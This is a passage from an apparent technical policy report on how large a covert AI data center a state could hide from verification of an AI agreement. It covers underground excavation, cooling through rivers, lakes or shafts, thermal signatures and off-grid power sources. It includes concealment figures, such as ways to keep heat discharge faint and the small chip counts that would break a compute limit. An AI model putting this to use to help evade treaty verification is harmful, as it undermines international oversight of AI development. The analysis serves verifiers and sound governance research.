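Rock quality and water affect the price more. CEDD notes that Norwegian builders have traditionally relied on bolts and sprayed concrete, whereas Hong Kong's railway company wants a permanent lining to keep water out. At Hong Kong's prices, the lining adds about 70% to the cost of excavation and accounts for $110 million of the middle case's $270 million. Water pressure rises by about one atmosphere for every 10 m below the water table, so a deep cavern in wet, fractured rock needs a stronger lining or permanent pumping.

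Builders can excavate very large rooms in strong rock. The ice hockey hall that Norway excavated at Gjøvik for the 1994 Winter Olympics is 61 m wide, 91 m long and 25 m high. Its floor area of about 5,600 m² is nearly as large as the total floor area in the low case.

Ventilation and fire safety add running costs at any depth. Eccus's partner APL, a French data center engineering company, proposes to run its caverns without daily staff and lower the oxygen level to 13% to reduce the risk of fire. That would suit a warehouse of servers that rarely need repairs better than a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, which would need technicians in the halls for repairs several times a day.

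Access is a problem mainly for the heaviest equipment. Eccus plans a lift that carries 12 tonnes, which is ample for a rack. Large grid transformers can weigh more than 100 tonnes and need a tunnel wide enough for a heavy transporter. Lefdal's owners managed to install the transformers for their 2023 expansion in separate halls deep inside the mountain, to protect them from intruders and drones.

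### Small data centers for quick burial

Factory-built modules could shorten the installation work. In October 2026, two American companies, Traysar and Armada, announced plans to put AI data centers underground for the United States military. Traysar has a truck-based drilling platform called Terminus, and Armada makes transportable modular data centers. ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026), a Russian report, says that the companies intend to study combined designs and could link several buried sites into one network. The announcement is not evidence that they have buried a working data center.

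China has also invested in underground facilities to conceal and protect all parts of its military, according to a 2023 Pentagon report to Congress cited by Traysar (2026). Traysar has a commercial interest in the threat being taken seriously, but China has undertaken this kind of construction before, with Project 816.

The modules are already on sale. Armada's Leviathan supports up to 1.77 MW of IT load. w.media's *Armada targets sovereign AI with 10 MW Orion debut* (2026) describes a larger model, launched in August, that customers can install inside existing structures. Gliddon (2026), in *WinDC partners with Armada for modular, portable AI data centres*, reports that each module takes about three months to get running. Armada (2026) announced an order in August for five Leviathans, totalling more than 9 MW, for delivery by the first quarter of 2027.

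Torus promises its 1.2 MW blocks in 12 to 16 weeks, and *Torus Foundry launches as Torus raises $500m in a Magnetar-led round* (Dina, 2026) gives a range of 1 to 20 MW per site. This schedule is for surface sites that already have a grid connection. A state building underground would also have to excavate, and it would still have to supply power and remove the heat.

Matching the reference site would take 77 Leviathans or 14 Orions, but breaking a strict agreement would take far fewer. One Leviathan could power about 1,300 H100e with the reference site's chips, or 2,200 with the chips used at Abilene. At 10¹⁵ useful operations per H100e per second, these chips would pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in five to nine days.

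## Removing the heat of a hidden site

The reference site has to get rid of 150 MW of heat for as long as it runs, whether it is above or below ground. If the cooling stopped in a cavern with 30,000 m² of floor and a 7 m ceiling, the air inside would warm by about 0.6°C a second. The heat has to go into a heat sink outside the site, such as a river, the sea, the atmosphere or the surrounding rock. The choice of heat sink affects how much electricity cooling uses and where the site can be. The figures below leave out waste heat from any on-site generators, which would add to the load.

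### From the chip to the outdoors

Epoch AI describes two common ways of removing the chips' heat from a building's water loop. A water-cooled chiller is a refrigeration machine that moves the heat into a second water loop, which runs to an outdoor cooling tower, where the water cools by partly evaporating. An air-cooled chiller instead blows outside air over its coils, which uses far less water but more electricity.

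Many sites can do without refrigeration for most of the year. Heat flows unaided from warm water to anything colder, and many liquid-cooled servers accept supply water at 40°C. When the weather allows, the operator can send the building's water straight to a cooling tower, or to a dry cooler, which is a large radiator with fans. In round numbers typical of such equipment, each stage needs this much electricity:

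| Stage | Electricity per 100 MW of heat |
|---|---|
| Pumps for the chip coolant and building water | 1–2 MW |
| Cooling tower (fans and pumps) | 1–2 MW |
| Dry cooler (fans) | 1–4 MW |
| Water-cooled chiller | 14–20 MW |
| Air-cooled chiller | 25–33 MW |

Transformers and backup batteries waste perhaps another 6% of the IT power. A site with pumps and cooling towers but no chillers therefore has a PUE of about 1.10, the figure assumed for the reference site. If air-cooled chillers had to handle all the heat, the PUE would be between 1.35 and 1.44.

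Most of the possible penalty therefore comes from refrigeration. A hidden site needs refrigeration only if it cannot use cooling towers and dry coolers, which stand in the open, and has no cold water to use instead.

### Rivers and the sea

A river can replace all the outdoor equipment. Epoch AI mentions the option of pouring the hot water into one, which American law regulates because it can harm wildlife. Warming a cubic meter of water by 1°C takes 4.19 million joules, so the flow needed to carry off 150 MW with a rise of 10°C is:

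150 × 10⁶ ÷ (4.19 × 10⁶ × 10) ≈ 3.6 m³ per second

The site uses 310,000 m³ of cooling water a day, all of which goes back to the river. A pipe 1.5 m across can carry it at about 2 m a second.

Pumping the water takes little energy. With 15 m of resistance from the intake, a short pipe and the heat exchangers (where the river water cools the building's water without mixing with it), the pumps would draw about 0.7 MW. If the river were 10 km away, friction in the pipes there and back would add about 1.8 MW, or 1.2% of facility power. In a closed loop, the water coming down balances the water going up, so a site well above the river would not need extra energy to lift the water. At an assumed $4,000 per meter, the 20 km of pipe would cost $80 million, or 4% of the price of the servers and networking, and the trench for it would be harder to hide than the pumps' electricity use.

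Putting the site underground barely changes these figures. Moving the halls a kilometer further into a mountain adds a kilometer of pipe each way and about 0.2 MW of pumping. The Lefdal mine in Norway uses cold water from the fjord beside it, as a building on the shore could. Teague and colleagues report a cooling overhead of only 3% for Microsoft's Natick capsule, which shows that cooling with cold water takes little electricity, and the same physics applies at a larger scale.

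A large site has more trouble finding a big enough river. Once the warm water has mixed in fully, the reference site would heat a river of 100 m³ per second by 0.36°C and one of 1,000 m³ per second by 0.04°C. Teague and colleagues take 0.3°C, the low end of the natural variation in calmer ocean basins, as the largest warming that would go unnoticed at the surface of the sea. Applying that line to rivers is a rough guess, but it shows how flow would limit size:

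| Lowest seasonal flow of the river | Heat that warms it by 0.3°C | H100e at 1.5 kW each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m³ per second | 13 MW | 8,000 |
| 50 m³ per second | 63 MW | 42,000 |
| 120 m³ per second | 150 MW | 100,000 |
| 1,000 m³ per second | 1,260 MW | 840,000 |

A river's lowest flow matters more than its average because a training run continues through the dry months. A river that averages 200 m³ per second may fall to a quarter of that in late summer, and the site would then have to shut down chips or warm the river more. The limit on warming would be much tighter if a verifier could put thermometers in the water upstream and downstream of a suspected site, since these can measure differences of a few hundredths of a degree.

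Warm cooling water can also be a problem. The first Soviet plutonium reactor, at the Mayak complex in the Urals, ran at 170 to 190 MW in winter but about a fifth less, 140 to 150 MW, in summer, when its cooling water was warmer (Diakov 2011, *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*). AI chips would be less sensitive. Many servers can accept water at 40°C, so a river at 25°C could still cool them, though the pumps would have to work harder.

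### Cooling towers and lakes

Evaporative cooling needs far less water than a river intake, but the water that evaporates is lost. Each kilogram of water that evaporates carries away about 2.4 million joules. If evaporation removed all 150 MW of heat, the site would lose 62.5 kg of water a second, or 5,400 tonnes a day. Operators also drain some water to keep minerals from building up, which could bring the supply needed to about 7,000 tonnes a day. At 150 liters per person per day, that would meet the household needs of more than 45,000 people. A reservoir, a large well field or a city's water system could supply it, though the supplier's records would show a customer using as much water as a town.

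The Soviet Union decided against cooling towers at its first plutonium complex because their steam could reveal the site. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* quotes a November 1945 letter from Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, to Lavrenti Beria, the security chief in charge of it. Kurchatov expected the water in the towers to reach about 80°C and warned that the steam would make the plant easy to detect, especially in winter. He wanted to move the plant to Lake Kyzyltash, where the reactors could use lake water directly. Others objected that enemy pilots could navigate by the lake. Kurchatov answered that the area had many similarly shaped lakes, and the plant was built at Kyzyltash.

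An AI site's water would be closer to 45°C, but towers releasing 60 kg of vapor a second would still make fog on a cold day. The towers would also help outsiders estimate the site's size. *Somewhere in Siberia*, a CIA analyst's account of a Siberian nuclear power station, gives considerable importance to the number of its cooling towers. Visitors reported two to five, but American intelligence had known of six under construction in 1957, presumably three for each reactor.

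For each degree Celsius that a lake is heated above its normal temperature, its surface loses roughly an extra 35 W per m², partly through evaporation. A lake of 4 km² that took all the heat of the reference site would therefore settle about 1°C warmer. A larger lake would warm less on average, though the water near the outlet would still be warmer than the rest. A Landsat satellite later recorded a plume of hot water from the reactors at Kyzyltash. The lake was taking far more heat by then, since Diakov's figures for the five graphite reactors at Mayak add up to 4,600 MW at full power, about thirty times the load of the reference site.

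### Air through shafts

A state with no suitable water could blow the heat out through ventilation shafts. A cubic meter of air absorbs only about 1,200 joules per degree, less than a three-thousandth of what water does. If the air warms by 20°C on its way through, the flow is:

150 × 10⁶ ÷ (1,200 × 20) ≈ 6,200 m³ per second

At 10 m per second, which is fast for a mine shaft, this airflow would need eight exhaust shafts 10 m across and eight more for the intake. It comes to 22 million m³ an hour. *Plant inside the Mountain*, an article by Russia's state nuclear company Rosatom about an underground plutonium plant, puts the plant's ventilation at several million m³ an hour. That plant did not depend on air to cool its reactors.

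Dry coolers on the surface move about as much air, but only through a thin radiator, which resists the flow much less than long tunnels and shafts do. At a pressure of 1,000 to 2,000 pascals, a plausible range for a mine, fans that are 70% efficient would draw 9 to 18 MW. With pumps and electrical losses included, the PUE would be 1.15 to 1.23. Halving the temperature rise to make the exhaust less noticeable would double the air flow, the number of shafts and the fan power.

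The state could also put cooling towers inside the mountain and blow the damp air out. Moist air carries more heat, so on a mild day about 1,600 m³ of air per second would be enough, and two large exhaust shafts might handle it. The site would also need a water supply, and fog would rise from the hillside in winter.

### Why the rock cannot take it

Rock seems an obvious heat sink for a cavern, and for a few days it is a good one. But it conducts heat slowly, so the layer next to the wall warms up and each further watt has to travel deeper. The standard formula for heat flowing into a thick solid from a surface held at a constant temperature is:

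heat per m² = temperature difference × √(conductivity × heat capacity ÷ (π × time))

Granite that conducts heat well carries about 3.5 W per meter per degree and stores 2.5 million joules per m³ per degree. If the walls stay 20°C warmer than the rock was originally, each square meter of wall is absorbing 5.9 W after a year. Absorbing 150 MW at that rate would require about 25 km² of wall, and more in most other rock.

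Tunnels 12 m wide and 7 m high have about 38 m² of floor, walls and roof per meter of length. The site would need about 650 km of them. Excavating them at $300 per m³ would cost about $17 billion, more than eight times the price of the servers, even without a lining. The cavern estimated earlier at $270 million has about 200,000 m² of surface, and after a year it would be absorbing a little over 1 MW of heat.

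A 90-day run would need less wall, but still more than 6 km². The walls would absorb heat twice as fast after 90 days as after a year, and the average over the 90 days would be twice the rate on day 90, or about 24 W per m². Storing the heat in a flooded mine would take 14 million m³ of water, about nine times the volume of Project 816, if the water warmed by 20°C during the run.

### The reactors under the mountain at Zheleznogorsk

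The Soviet Union removed far more heat than this from inside a mountain for decades. It built three plutonium reactors in tunnels at Zheleznogorsk, a closed Siberian city then called Krasnoyarsk-26, to protect them from an American nuclear attack. Atomic Archive's *C.I.S.'s Nuclear Facilities* puts the plant 200 to 250 m underground. Diakov gives each reactor a design power of 1,450 MW of heat, later raised to 2,000 MW. With all three at full power, the plant would have released 6,000 MW of heat, forty times as much as the reference site.

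Nuclear Engineering International reports that all three reactors used cooling water from the Yenisei, one of the largest rivers in the world. In two of them, according to Diakov, the water passed through the reactor once and returned to the river. The third also heated the city and generated electricity. It ran from December 1963 until April 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia starts decommissioning plutonium-producing reactor*. Below the dam at Krasnoyarsk, the river carries between 2,000 and 8,000 m³ per second. Even if all 6,000 MW had gone into the river, the water would have warmed by only 0.2 to 0.7°C after mixing. The reference site would warm it by less than 0.02°C.

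Reactors need less cooling water than chips for the same amount of heat, because they can heat the water much more. After 1954, the first Mayak reactor used 7,000 m³ of water an hour, which left at up to 95°C, and ran at an average power of about 600 MW, according to Diakov. These figures imply a temperature rise of about 74°C. With the same rise, the three Zheleznogorsk reactors together would have needed 19 m³ per second, only about five times the flow of the reference site for forty times the heat. An AI site as powerful as Zheleznogorsk would need more than 140 m³ per second at a 10°C rise, and pipes large enough to carry it.

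Outsiders found the plant early, but it is not clear that its heat helped them. *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (Burr, 2018) summarizes a report by someone who had been there in mid-1957 and described eight watchtowers, workshops entirely underground, sweating workers and "tremendous heat" rising from the elevator shaft. By Diakov's dates, the first reactor did not start until August 1958, so this heat must have come from something else. It suggests that the builders had trouble ventilating the tunnels even before the reactors added their heat.

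By 1965, according to Bukharin, American intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet center producing plutonium or enriched uranium, including Zheleznogorsk. The American name for the site was Dodonovo. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's imagery study *Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex* (1970) lists two 35-kilovolt power lines to the underground area, tunnel entrances, a concrete plant, a demolished labor camp, and steam pipes running from surface heating plants to the tunnels. The pipes carried heat into the mountain, and according to Rosatom's article, the underground plant had to warm its incoming air in winter.

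The study covers the city and its industrial area, so it doesn't show whether analysts also saw warm water in the river. But the project had many other visible signs. Some 27,000 prisoners worked on the tunnels, and crews removed several million cubic meters of rock, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A 150 MW AI site would need a small fraction of that labor and excavation.

The reactors' cooling water left a radioactive trace in the river, which an AI site's cooling water would not. *Migration of radioactive contaminants discharged into the Yenisei river* (2010) describes regular measurements of the reactors' radioactive discharge as far as 890 km downstream. Once water from a data center has mixed and cooled, little distinguishes it from the rest of the river.

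### What heat sensors could add to the cost

Heat takes centuries to pass through 100 m of rock, so the ground above a deep cavern would stay at its normal temperature. Heat from an earth-covered building could reach the surface within a year, but only at a few watts per m², while sunlight averages perhaps 200 W per m² over a day. A verifier would therefore have to look for heat at the shafts and water outlets where it leaves the site.

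Satellites can detect large warm discharges into water. Teague and colleagues cite a study that tracked the plume of a South Korean nuclear plant up to 100 km out to sea. But that plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW. If this is its electrical output, it would produce about twice that much waste heat, more than seventy times as much as the reference site. The plant also releases its heat at the sea's surface in one place. Landsat 8's thermal images have a resolution of only 100 m, and clouds often block the view. HotSat-2, a newer commercial satellite, has a resolution of 3.5 m but lacks the pair of infrared channels needed to measure the sea's true temperature.

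Teague and colleagues calculate that a current of 0.17 m per second would keep the warming below 0.3°C if a 200 MW site released its heat on the seabed. In a lake or sheltered inlet with almost no current, 150 MW would warm the surface by about 0.7°C, or by 2.4°C in summer, when only the top 10 m mix. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but they show that still water is a much worse choice than flowing water for a large site.

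A site with enough flowing water could keep the heat signal from its discharge faint at little extra cost, because the current does most of the diluting for free. If the state had to release the heat at a rise of 2°C instead of 10°C, it would need 18 m³ of water per second, and the pumps at a site close to the river would draw 3.3 MW instead of 0.7 MW. The extra 2.6 MW is less than 2% of facility power. The larger intake and outlet would cost more to build and would be easier to notice.

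Venting the heat as hot air is worse for the state. HotSat-2 lacks channels that matter for measuring the sea, but a sensor needs only contrast to pick out a shaft mouth 20°C warmer than the surrounding hillside. The shafts would also be visible in ordinary photographs.

### PUE and lost computing

For a program limited to 150 MW of facility power, each way of cooling leaves this much computing over 90 days:

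| Cooling | PUE | H100e running | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open reference site | 1.10 | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| River or sea, up to 10 km away | 1.08–1.11 | 99,000–102,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Air through shafts | 1.15–1.23 | 89,000–96,000 | 2.8–2.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Air-cooled chillers for all the heat | 1.35–1.44 | 76,000–81,000 | 2.4–2.5 × 10²⁶ |

A hidden site with good access to cold water loses almost no computing and may do slightly better than an open site with cooling towers. A site cooled by air loses 4 to 11% of its computing. Only full-time refrigeration reduces computing by as much as a quarter, and a site of this size would need more than a hundred air-cooled chillers, so it would lose efficiency without becoming much easier to hide.

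Heating a town with the waste heat is possible but inefficient. Diakov describes a Soviet reactor near Tomsk that supplied 200 MW of heat to homes, more than the reference site produces. But water from AI chips is too cool for most older heating networks. Heat pumps could raise its temperature, but they would use about a quarter of the site's electricity and result in a PUE near 1.44. In summer the town would use very little heat, so the site would need a second heat sink.

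These PUE estimates assume that the equipment works as designed. Silt, mussels and algae clog water intakes, and the operators of a hidden site may not be able to bring in divers or a dredger whenever they need them. A blocked intake would stop the whole cluster within minutes. A second intake would reduce this risk, but it would cost tens of millions of dollars and give the verifier another structure to find.

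### Water as a limit on where a site can be

To be cooled cheaply, a large hidden site must therefore be near a coast, a big lake or a river that carries at least 100 m³ per second in its driest month. An underground site also needs sound rock close by, a road for heavy equipment and a supply of electricity. Norway's fjords have most of these within a few kilometers of one another. A dry inland plateau with excellent rock may lack usable water, and a river delta lacks sound rock. A large country still has many possible sites, but far fewer than its total area suggests, and a verifier can concentrate its search on the banks of suitable rivers and lakes.

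A state that wants to stay away from water has to accept the shafts or a smaller site. A smaller site may still be large enough to break the agreement. A cluster of 1,000 H100e drawing 1.5 MW can be cooled with only 36 liters of river water a second, by evaporating 54 tonnes of water a day, or through a single exhaust shaft 3 m wide. Koopmanschap and Barten note that facilities of about this size normally use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. With these chillers, the PUE might be 1.4, which would require about 0.4 MW more power than a PUE of 1.1.

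## Generating electricity off the grid

When a data center draws 150 MW from the public grid, the utility has a record of it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a cheating state can avoid such records at any scale by generating electricity off the grid, at or near the site. They also note that inspectors can read the records only if the utility cooperates. A state that controls its utilities might withhold or falsify them. Paying for a private power plant therefore makes sense mainly where an agreement gives inspectors access to utility records, or where no high-capacity power line reaches the site.

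### Fuel and extra heat

Generators that are 40% efficient have to burn 375 MW of fuel to produce the reference site's 150 MW of electricity. Diesel releases about 43 million joules per kilogram, so the site would burn about 750 tonnes a day, enough to fill 25 road tankers carrying 30 tonnes each. A 90-day training run would use about 68,000 tonnes, roughly the cargo of a mid-sized ocean tanker.

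The equivalent in natural gas is about 650 tonnes, or 30 million cubic feet, a day. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis of American sites that generate their own electricity, gives a contract figure of 150 million cubic feet a day for 750 MW of gas engines, which implies the same rate per megawatt. A trailer of compressed gas carries roughly 10 tonnes, so the reference site would need 65 deliveries a day. Some suppliers truck in gas while a data center waits for its pipeline, but a site this large eventually needs the pipeline.

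Pipelines are cheap compared with chips, but their schedules are less certain. One Texas developer has budgeted $120 million for a 31-mile extension. Transwestern, a pipeline company, had a contract to supply Oracle's Project Jupiter campus in New Mexico from August 2026. It missed that date, when it still had no approved route, and now plans to open the line in February 2027. A state that can overrule objectors would lose less time to permits but would still have to dig a long trench.

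All 375 MW of the fuel's energy becomes heat. The generators release 225 MW and the chips release the other 150 MW, so the site has to remove 2.5 times as much heat as it would on grid power. Removing it all with river water that warms by 10°C would take 9 m³ of water a second instead of 3.6.

A gas turbine discharges most of its waste heat in its exhaust. Generating 150 MW produces about 400 kg of exhaust gas a second at around 500°C. An underground plant would need a shaft 7 or 8 m across to carry the gas away at 20 m per second, and another for incoming air. These shafts would require much less excavation than air cooling for the chips, but the gas would leave the shaft hundreds of degrees hotter than the hillside. Diesel and gas engines release about half their waste heat through radiators, so they also need a large flow of air or water.

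### Four ways to supply 150 MW

The capital costs below, except for diesel, come from *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) by EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. The costs per megawatt-hour for turbines and diesel engines are estimates for a plant that runs all the time.

| Source | Capital cost per kW | Cost per MWh | Delivery time | Capacity to install for 150 MW | Largest proven size |
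|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbines | $2,275 | $80–120 | 4 months if rented, about 2 years if new and in stock | 175–250 MW | 1,498 MW (xAI's two sites) |
| Diesel engines | about $1,000 | $220–300 | 8–19 months | 170–250 MW | 573 MW (Jordan) |
| New hydropower | $3,280 | $65 | 4 years or more | about 300 MW on a seasonal river | 22,500 MW (Three Gorges, China) |
| Small reactors | $9,831 | $88–214 | 6 years or more | about 225 MW | 210 MW (Shidao Bay, China) |

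An off-grid site needs spare generators because it has no other supply when one fails. *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas's survey of 59 American data center projects with their own power plants, describes an order by the cloud company Nebius for 328 MW of fuel cells, of which about 250 MW is guaranteed. At that ratio, the reference site would need about 200 MW of fuel cells. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is to have 2,580 MW of gas engines for 1,400 MW of IT power. At that ratio, the reference site would need about 250 MW of engines for its 136 MW of IT power, though some of OpenAI's engines may be for later growth.

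A training site can manage with less backup power because the operators can restart the run from the last saved copy of the model if the power fails. If a state installed five 35 MW turbines and one broke down, the other four would supply 140 MW, enough for 93% of the chips.

**Gas turbines.** The turbines in the table are aeroderivatives, which are jet engines adapted to drive a generator. EIA's example 211 MW plant would cost $480 million, about a quarter of the price of the reference site's servers and networking. Fuel adds $33 per megawatt-hour at $3.45 per million British thermal units, the American gas price assumed in Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), and upkeep adds about $8. If the state installs 225 MW, the plant adds $40 per megawatt-hour with its cost spread over ten years, or $80 over five. Imported liquefied gas at three times the American price would add another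 $65.

Published figures for this kind of plant are much higher. Lazard gives $144 to $276 per megawatt-hour, and EIA's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) gives $173. Both treat simple gas turbines as reserve plants. Lazard assumes they run only 10 to 15% of the time, so the cost of the machinery is spread over far fewer megawatt-hours.

Delivery times are harder to predict than costs. According to Holbrook and colleagues, manufacturers have sold out of turbines, and their first open delivery slots are after 2030. One buyer took over another customer's slot for 16% more than the fixed price, or 46% more with all costs included. Yet GE Vernova says it can install a trailer-mounted 35 MW turbine in 14 days once the customer has the turbine. A state with its own turbine factories can put its own orders first.

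Diesel engines would use about $190 of fuel per megawatt-hour of electricity if diesel cost $900 a tonne, and $250 if it cost $1,200. Buying and maintaining the engines adds $30 to $50 per megawatt-hour. Engine factories have shorter queues than turbine factories. A developer in West Virginia ordered 2,000 MW of Caterpillar gas engines in January 2026 for delivery between September 2026 and August 2027, and diesel engines of similar size use many of the same parts. A 150 MW plant would be much smaller than an existing 573 MW plant in Jordan, which has 38 engines that can burn either oil or gas.

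Diesel's main advantage is that the operator can store it. Two weeks' supply for the reference site is 10,500 tonnes, which fits in a few large tanks. Engines also need little major maintenance over a short program. Holbrook and colleagues put a Caterpillar engine's first major service at 20,000 running hours, and a 90-day run takes 2,160 hours.

**Hydropower.** Water turbines burn no fuel, so they add no heat beyond the chips' own 150 MW, and the water that drives them can also cool the chips. With a drop of 100 m, generating 150 MW takes about 170 m³ of water a second, and the site's heat would warm that water by 0.2°C. Engineers often put the turbines underground. At Baihetan in southwestern China, caverns on both sides of the river hold turbines with a total capacity of 16,000 MW.

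The dam and reservoir would still be visible. EIA models hydropower as seasonal because output follows the rain, and it allows four years to build even a 100 MW plant. A state could save most of that time by taking 150 MW from an existing dam, and a large national grid could easily replace the lost power. That would be the cheapest of the four options, but a verifier can list every dam of that size and search the land around each one.

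At EIA's price, 150 MW of small reactors would cost $1.5 billion before any spares, or three quarters of the cost of the servers. Estimates of the running cost vary widely. EIA's estimate of $88 per megawatt-hour is for advanced nuclear plants in general and includes tax credits. Lazard's estimate of $214 is based on the published budgets of three small-reactor projects, and Lazard calls it highly illustrative because none of them will operate before 2030.

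### Whether expensive power could stop a program

Running at 150 MW for a year uses 1.31 million megawatt-hours, or about 1.3 TWh. The bill at a cheap and a very expensive price would be:

| Price per MWh | 90 days | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $19 million | $79 million | $394 million |
| $300 | $97 million | $394 million | $2.0 billion |

A year of electricity adds 4% to the $2 billion price of the reference site's servers and networking at $60 per megawatt-hour, and 20% at $300. It would cost as much as the equipment at about $1,500. The newest chips need about a quarter of the power, so even at $300 their electricity would cost around $100 million a year.

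Commercial buyers already pay far more for computing than even expensive electricity would cost. Thomas calculates that Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius $11.6 million a year for each megawatt of chips in New Jersey. At $300 per megawatt-hour, electricity would cost $2.6 million a year for each megawatt.

Expensive power is therefore unlikely to deter a state that can afford the chips from cheating. The expense matters more for a program that runs for many years, since five years of power at $300 would cost as much as the servers. A state with little money and a stock of old, inefficient chips might also find the bill too high. For most others, getting the machines and bringing in the fuel would be harder than paying for them.

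### Naval reactors

A nuclear reactor needs no daily fuel deliveries and has no exhaust, so it would avoid two of the main drawbacks of off-grid power. Scher and Thiergart cite American naval reactors as a sign that substantial covert generation may be possible. They put the electrical output of these reactors at tens to low hundreds of megawatts each and note that at least 100 exist. They think it would be difficult but feasible to covertly set up hundreds of megawatts for a training run spread over many sites.

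Most of a naval reactor's power turns the ship's propellers, so a state would have to fit larger generators before the reactor could run a data center. A typical attack submarine's reactor delivers roughly 30 MW to the propeller shaft. The reference site would need five such reactors, or six with a spare. Two reactors of the kind used in the newest American aircraft carriers might be enough, but no other country builds naval reactors that large.

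Six countries have built nuclear submarines that are in service: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and India. Brazil has worked on a submarine reactor since the late 1970s and has not yet put one to sea. For almost every other state, a naval reactor would be harder to build than the AI site it was meant to power.

Those six states also want the reactors for their navies. American shipyards have recently delivered little more than one attack submarine a year, against a goal of two. Diverting six reactors would take about five years of that output. Britain and France each have only about ten nuclear submarines. China is expanding its fleet and has more room to build extra reactors, but unless its reactor factories grew too, each reactor sent to a data center would leave the navy with one fewer.

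Building a new plant around ship reactors can also be slow. Russia began building the *Akademik Lomonosov*, a floating power station with two reactors based on an icebreaker design, in 2007 and connected it to a grid in December 2019. It supplies 70 MW, less than half of what the reference site needs. A navy with a running production line could work faster, but an American attack submarine takes more than six years to build, and the navy orders the reactor parts about two years before construction starts.

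Reactors also make cooling harder. At the 33% efficiency EIA assumes for small reactors, generating and using 150 MW of electricity releases about 460 MW of heat in total. None of it can leave through a smokestack, so the river must absorb three times as much heat as the chips alone would release.

Naval reactors show that engineers can fit a power plant of useful size into a small space, but they provide little evidence about whether a covert program could get one. Scher and Thiergart's argument is stronger without naval reactors, because the sites they consider hold 5,000 chips and draw 6 MW. Four 2 MW diesel engines, including a spare, could power such a site on one 30-tonne tanker of fuel a day.

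### Chooz A

France has shown that a power reactor can work underground. The Chooz A reactor stood in caverns in a hillside beside the river Meuse. A French-Belgian company began building it in 1962 and connected it to the grid in April 1967. It eventually supplied 305 MW, twice the reference site's needs, and ran until 1991. The builders put it in rock to contain radioactive material in an accident. They did not keep the project secret.

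Even this plant had only its reactor and safety systems in the caverns, while the turbine and generator stood outside. A state that wanted everything out of sight would also have to excavate a turbine hall, which would add to the cost but could be done with ordinary methods.

Chooz A, a reactor in underground caverns, took a little over five years to build. Yankee Rowe, an American surface reactor also designed by Westinghouse, took three. The caverns may account for some of the difference, but Chooz A was also larger and the first reactor of its type in France. Soon after it opened, damage inside the reactor vessel kept it out of service for about two years. Such an outage would have halted the entire program at a covert site with one reactor and no other power supply.

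The reactor at Chooz needed a large river for cooling. At full power it produced 1,040 MW of heat, and more than 700 MW of that went into the Meuse. Two much larger reactors now operate at the site, and in August 2020 their owner had to stop both because the river was too low.

Chooz A is good evidence that a state with an established nuclear industry and five years or more could generate 150 MW inside a mountain. That would be too slow for a state that wants to start training within two years of signing an agreement.

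### On-site power at open AI sites

Private power plants were rare at data centers until xAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis. The company brought in mobile gas generators in June 2024 and powered its first chips in early September, about four months after work on the site began. That first cluster had about 100,000 H100s, which is also the size of the reference site. By mid-2026, according to Thomas, Colossus 1 and 2 had 1,498 MW of gas turbines in operation.

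xAI put the power plant for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi, which let it run turbines for up to 12 months as temporary equipment without an air permit. The state's Permit Board approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines and 1,200 MW in March 2026. The speed came partly from favorable rules, and a government that hid its own site could exempt it from all of them.

A covert program that generated its own electricity would also have to handle rapid swings in demand. Thousands of chips working on one training run start and stop calculating together, so the power they draw jumps up and down. At Colossus 1 it swung by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which wears out the shafts of turbines and generators. xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to smooth the load. At EIA's price, a 150 MW battery that can run at full power for four hours costs about $230 million, but smoothing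 needs much less storage.

Many companies now plan to follow xAI. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported 2 GW of on-site gas generation at data centers worldwide in March, with about 114 GW planned. Haubert (2026) predicts in *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* that on-site power will serve about 36% of the data center capacity added in the United States from 2026 to 2030. Most of this generation is still only planned. In Thomas's American survey, only 2.2% of the capacity was operating and another 1.2% was under construction.

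In November 2026 the US Army offered companies 25-year leases on land at nine bases for power plants and data centers. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the condition: "Proposals for a data center-only will not be considered." If the public grid fails, the site must restore power within an hour and maintain it for at least 14 days (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). Companies have until January 18, 2027 to apply, so nobody has built anything under the offer yet.

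Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that bring-your-own-generation policies for data centers could make off-grid power look normal. This is probably right in the United States. A verifier who noticed a gas plant beside a large building on an army base would have to rule out several innocent explanations, and might have trouble getting inspectors onto the base.

The effect is weaker outside the United States. Almost 90% of the projects in Bloomberg's count are American, and companies there build their own plants mainly because a grid connection takes years. In a country with plenty of grid power, a new private plant of 150 MW would still need an explanation. Smelters and refineries have long had such plants, but as more AI sites use them, rows of engines and batteries become a better reason to look closely at an undeclared building. Thomas was able to use satellite images to count 18 of the 32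 engines planned at one Ohio site.

The boom does more to ease supply than to tighten it, though not immediately, because today's orders fill the factories until after 2030. INNIO, an Austrian engine maker, expects to raise its output from 3,500 MW a year in 2025 to about 10,000 MW by 2030. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with large off-grid data center orders, up from 12 a year earlier, and put firm orders at 75,000 MW in total. The reference site needs about 225 MW, or 0.3% of that. If an agreement stopped companies from building new AI sites, manufacturers would need other buyers for many of these machines.

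## How large a single hidden site could be

Every hidden site needs electricity and gives off heat, and both become harder to conceal as the site grows. Above some size, a site can't be hidden, but published figures for that size describe different things. The search limit is the smallest site that searchers reliably find when the owner makes no effort to hide it. The concealment ceiling is the largest site that a determined state could keep hidden. The construction ceiling is the largest site the state could build if it had to keep the digging, cooling and power supply out of sight.

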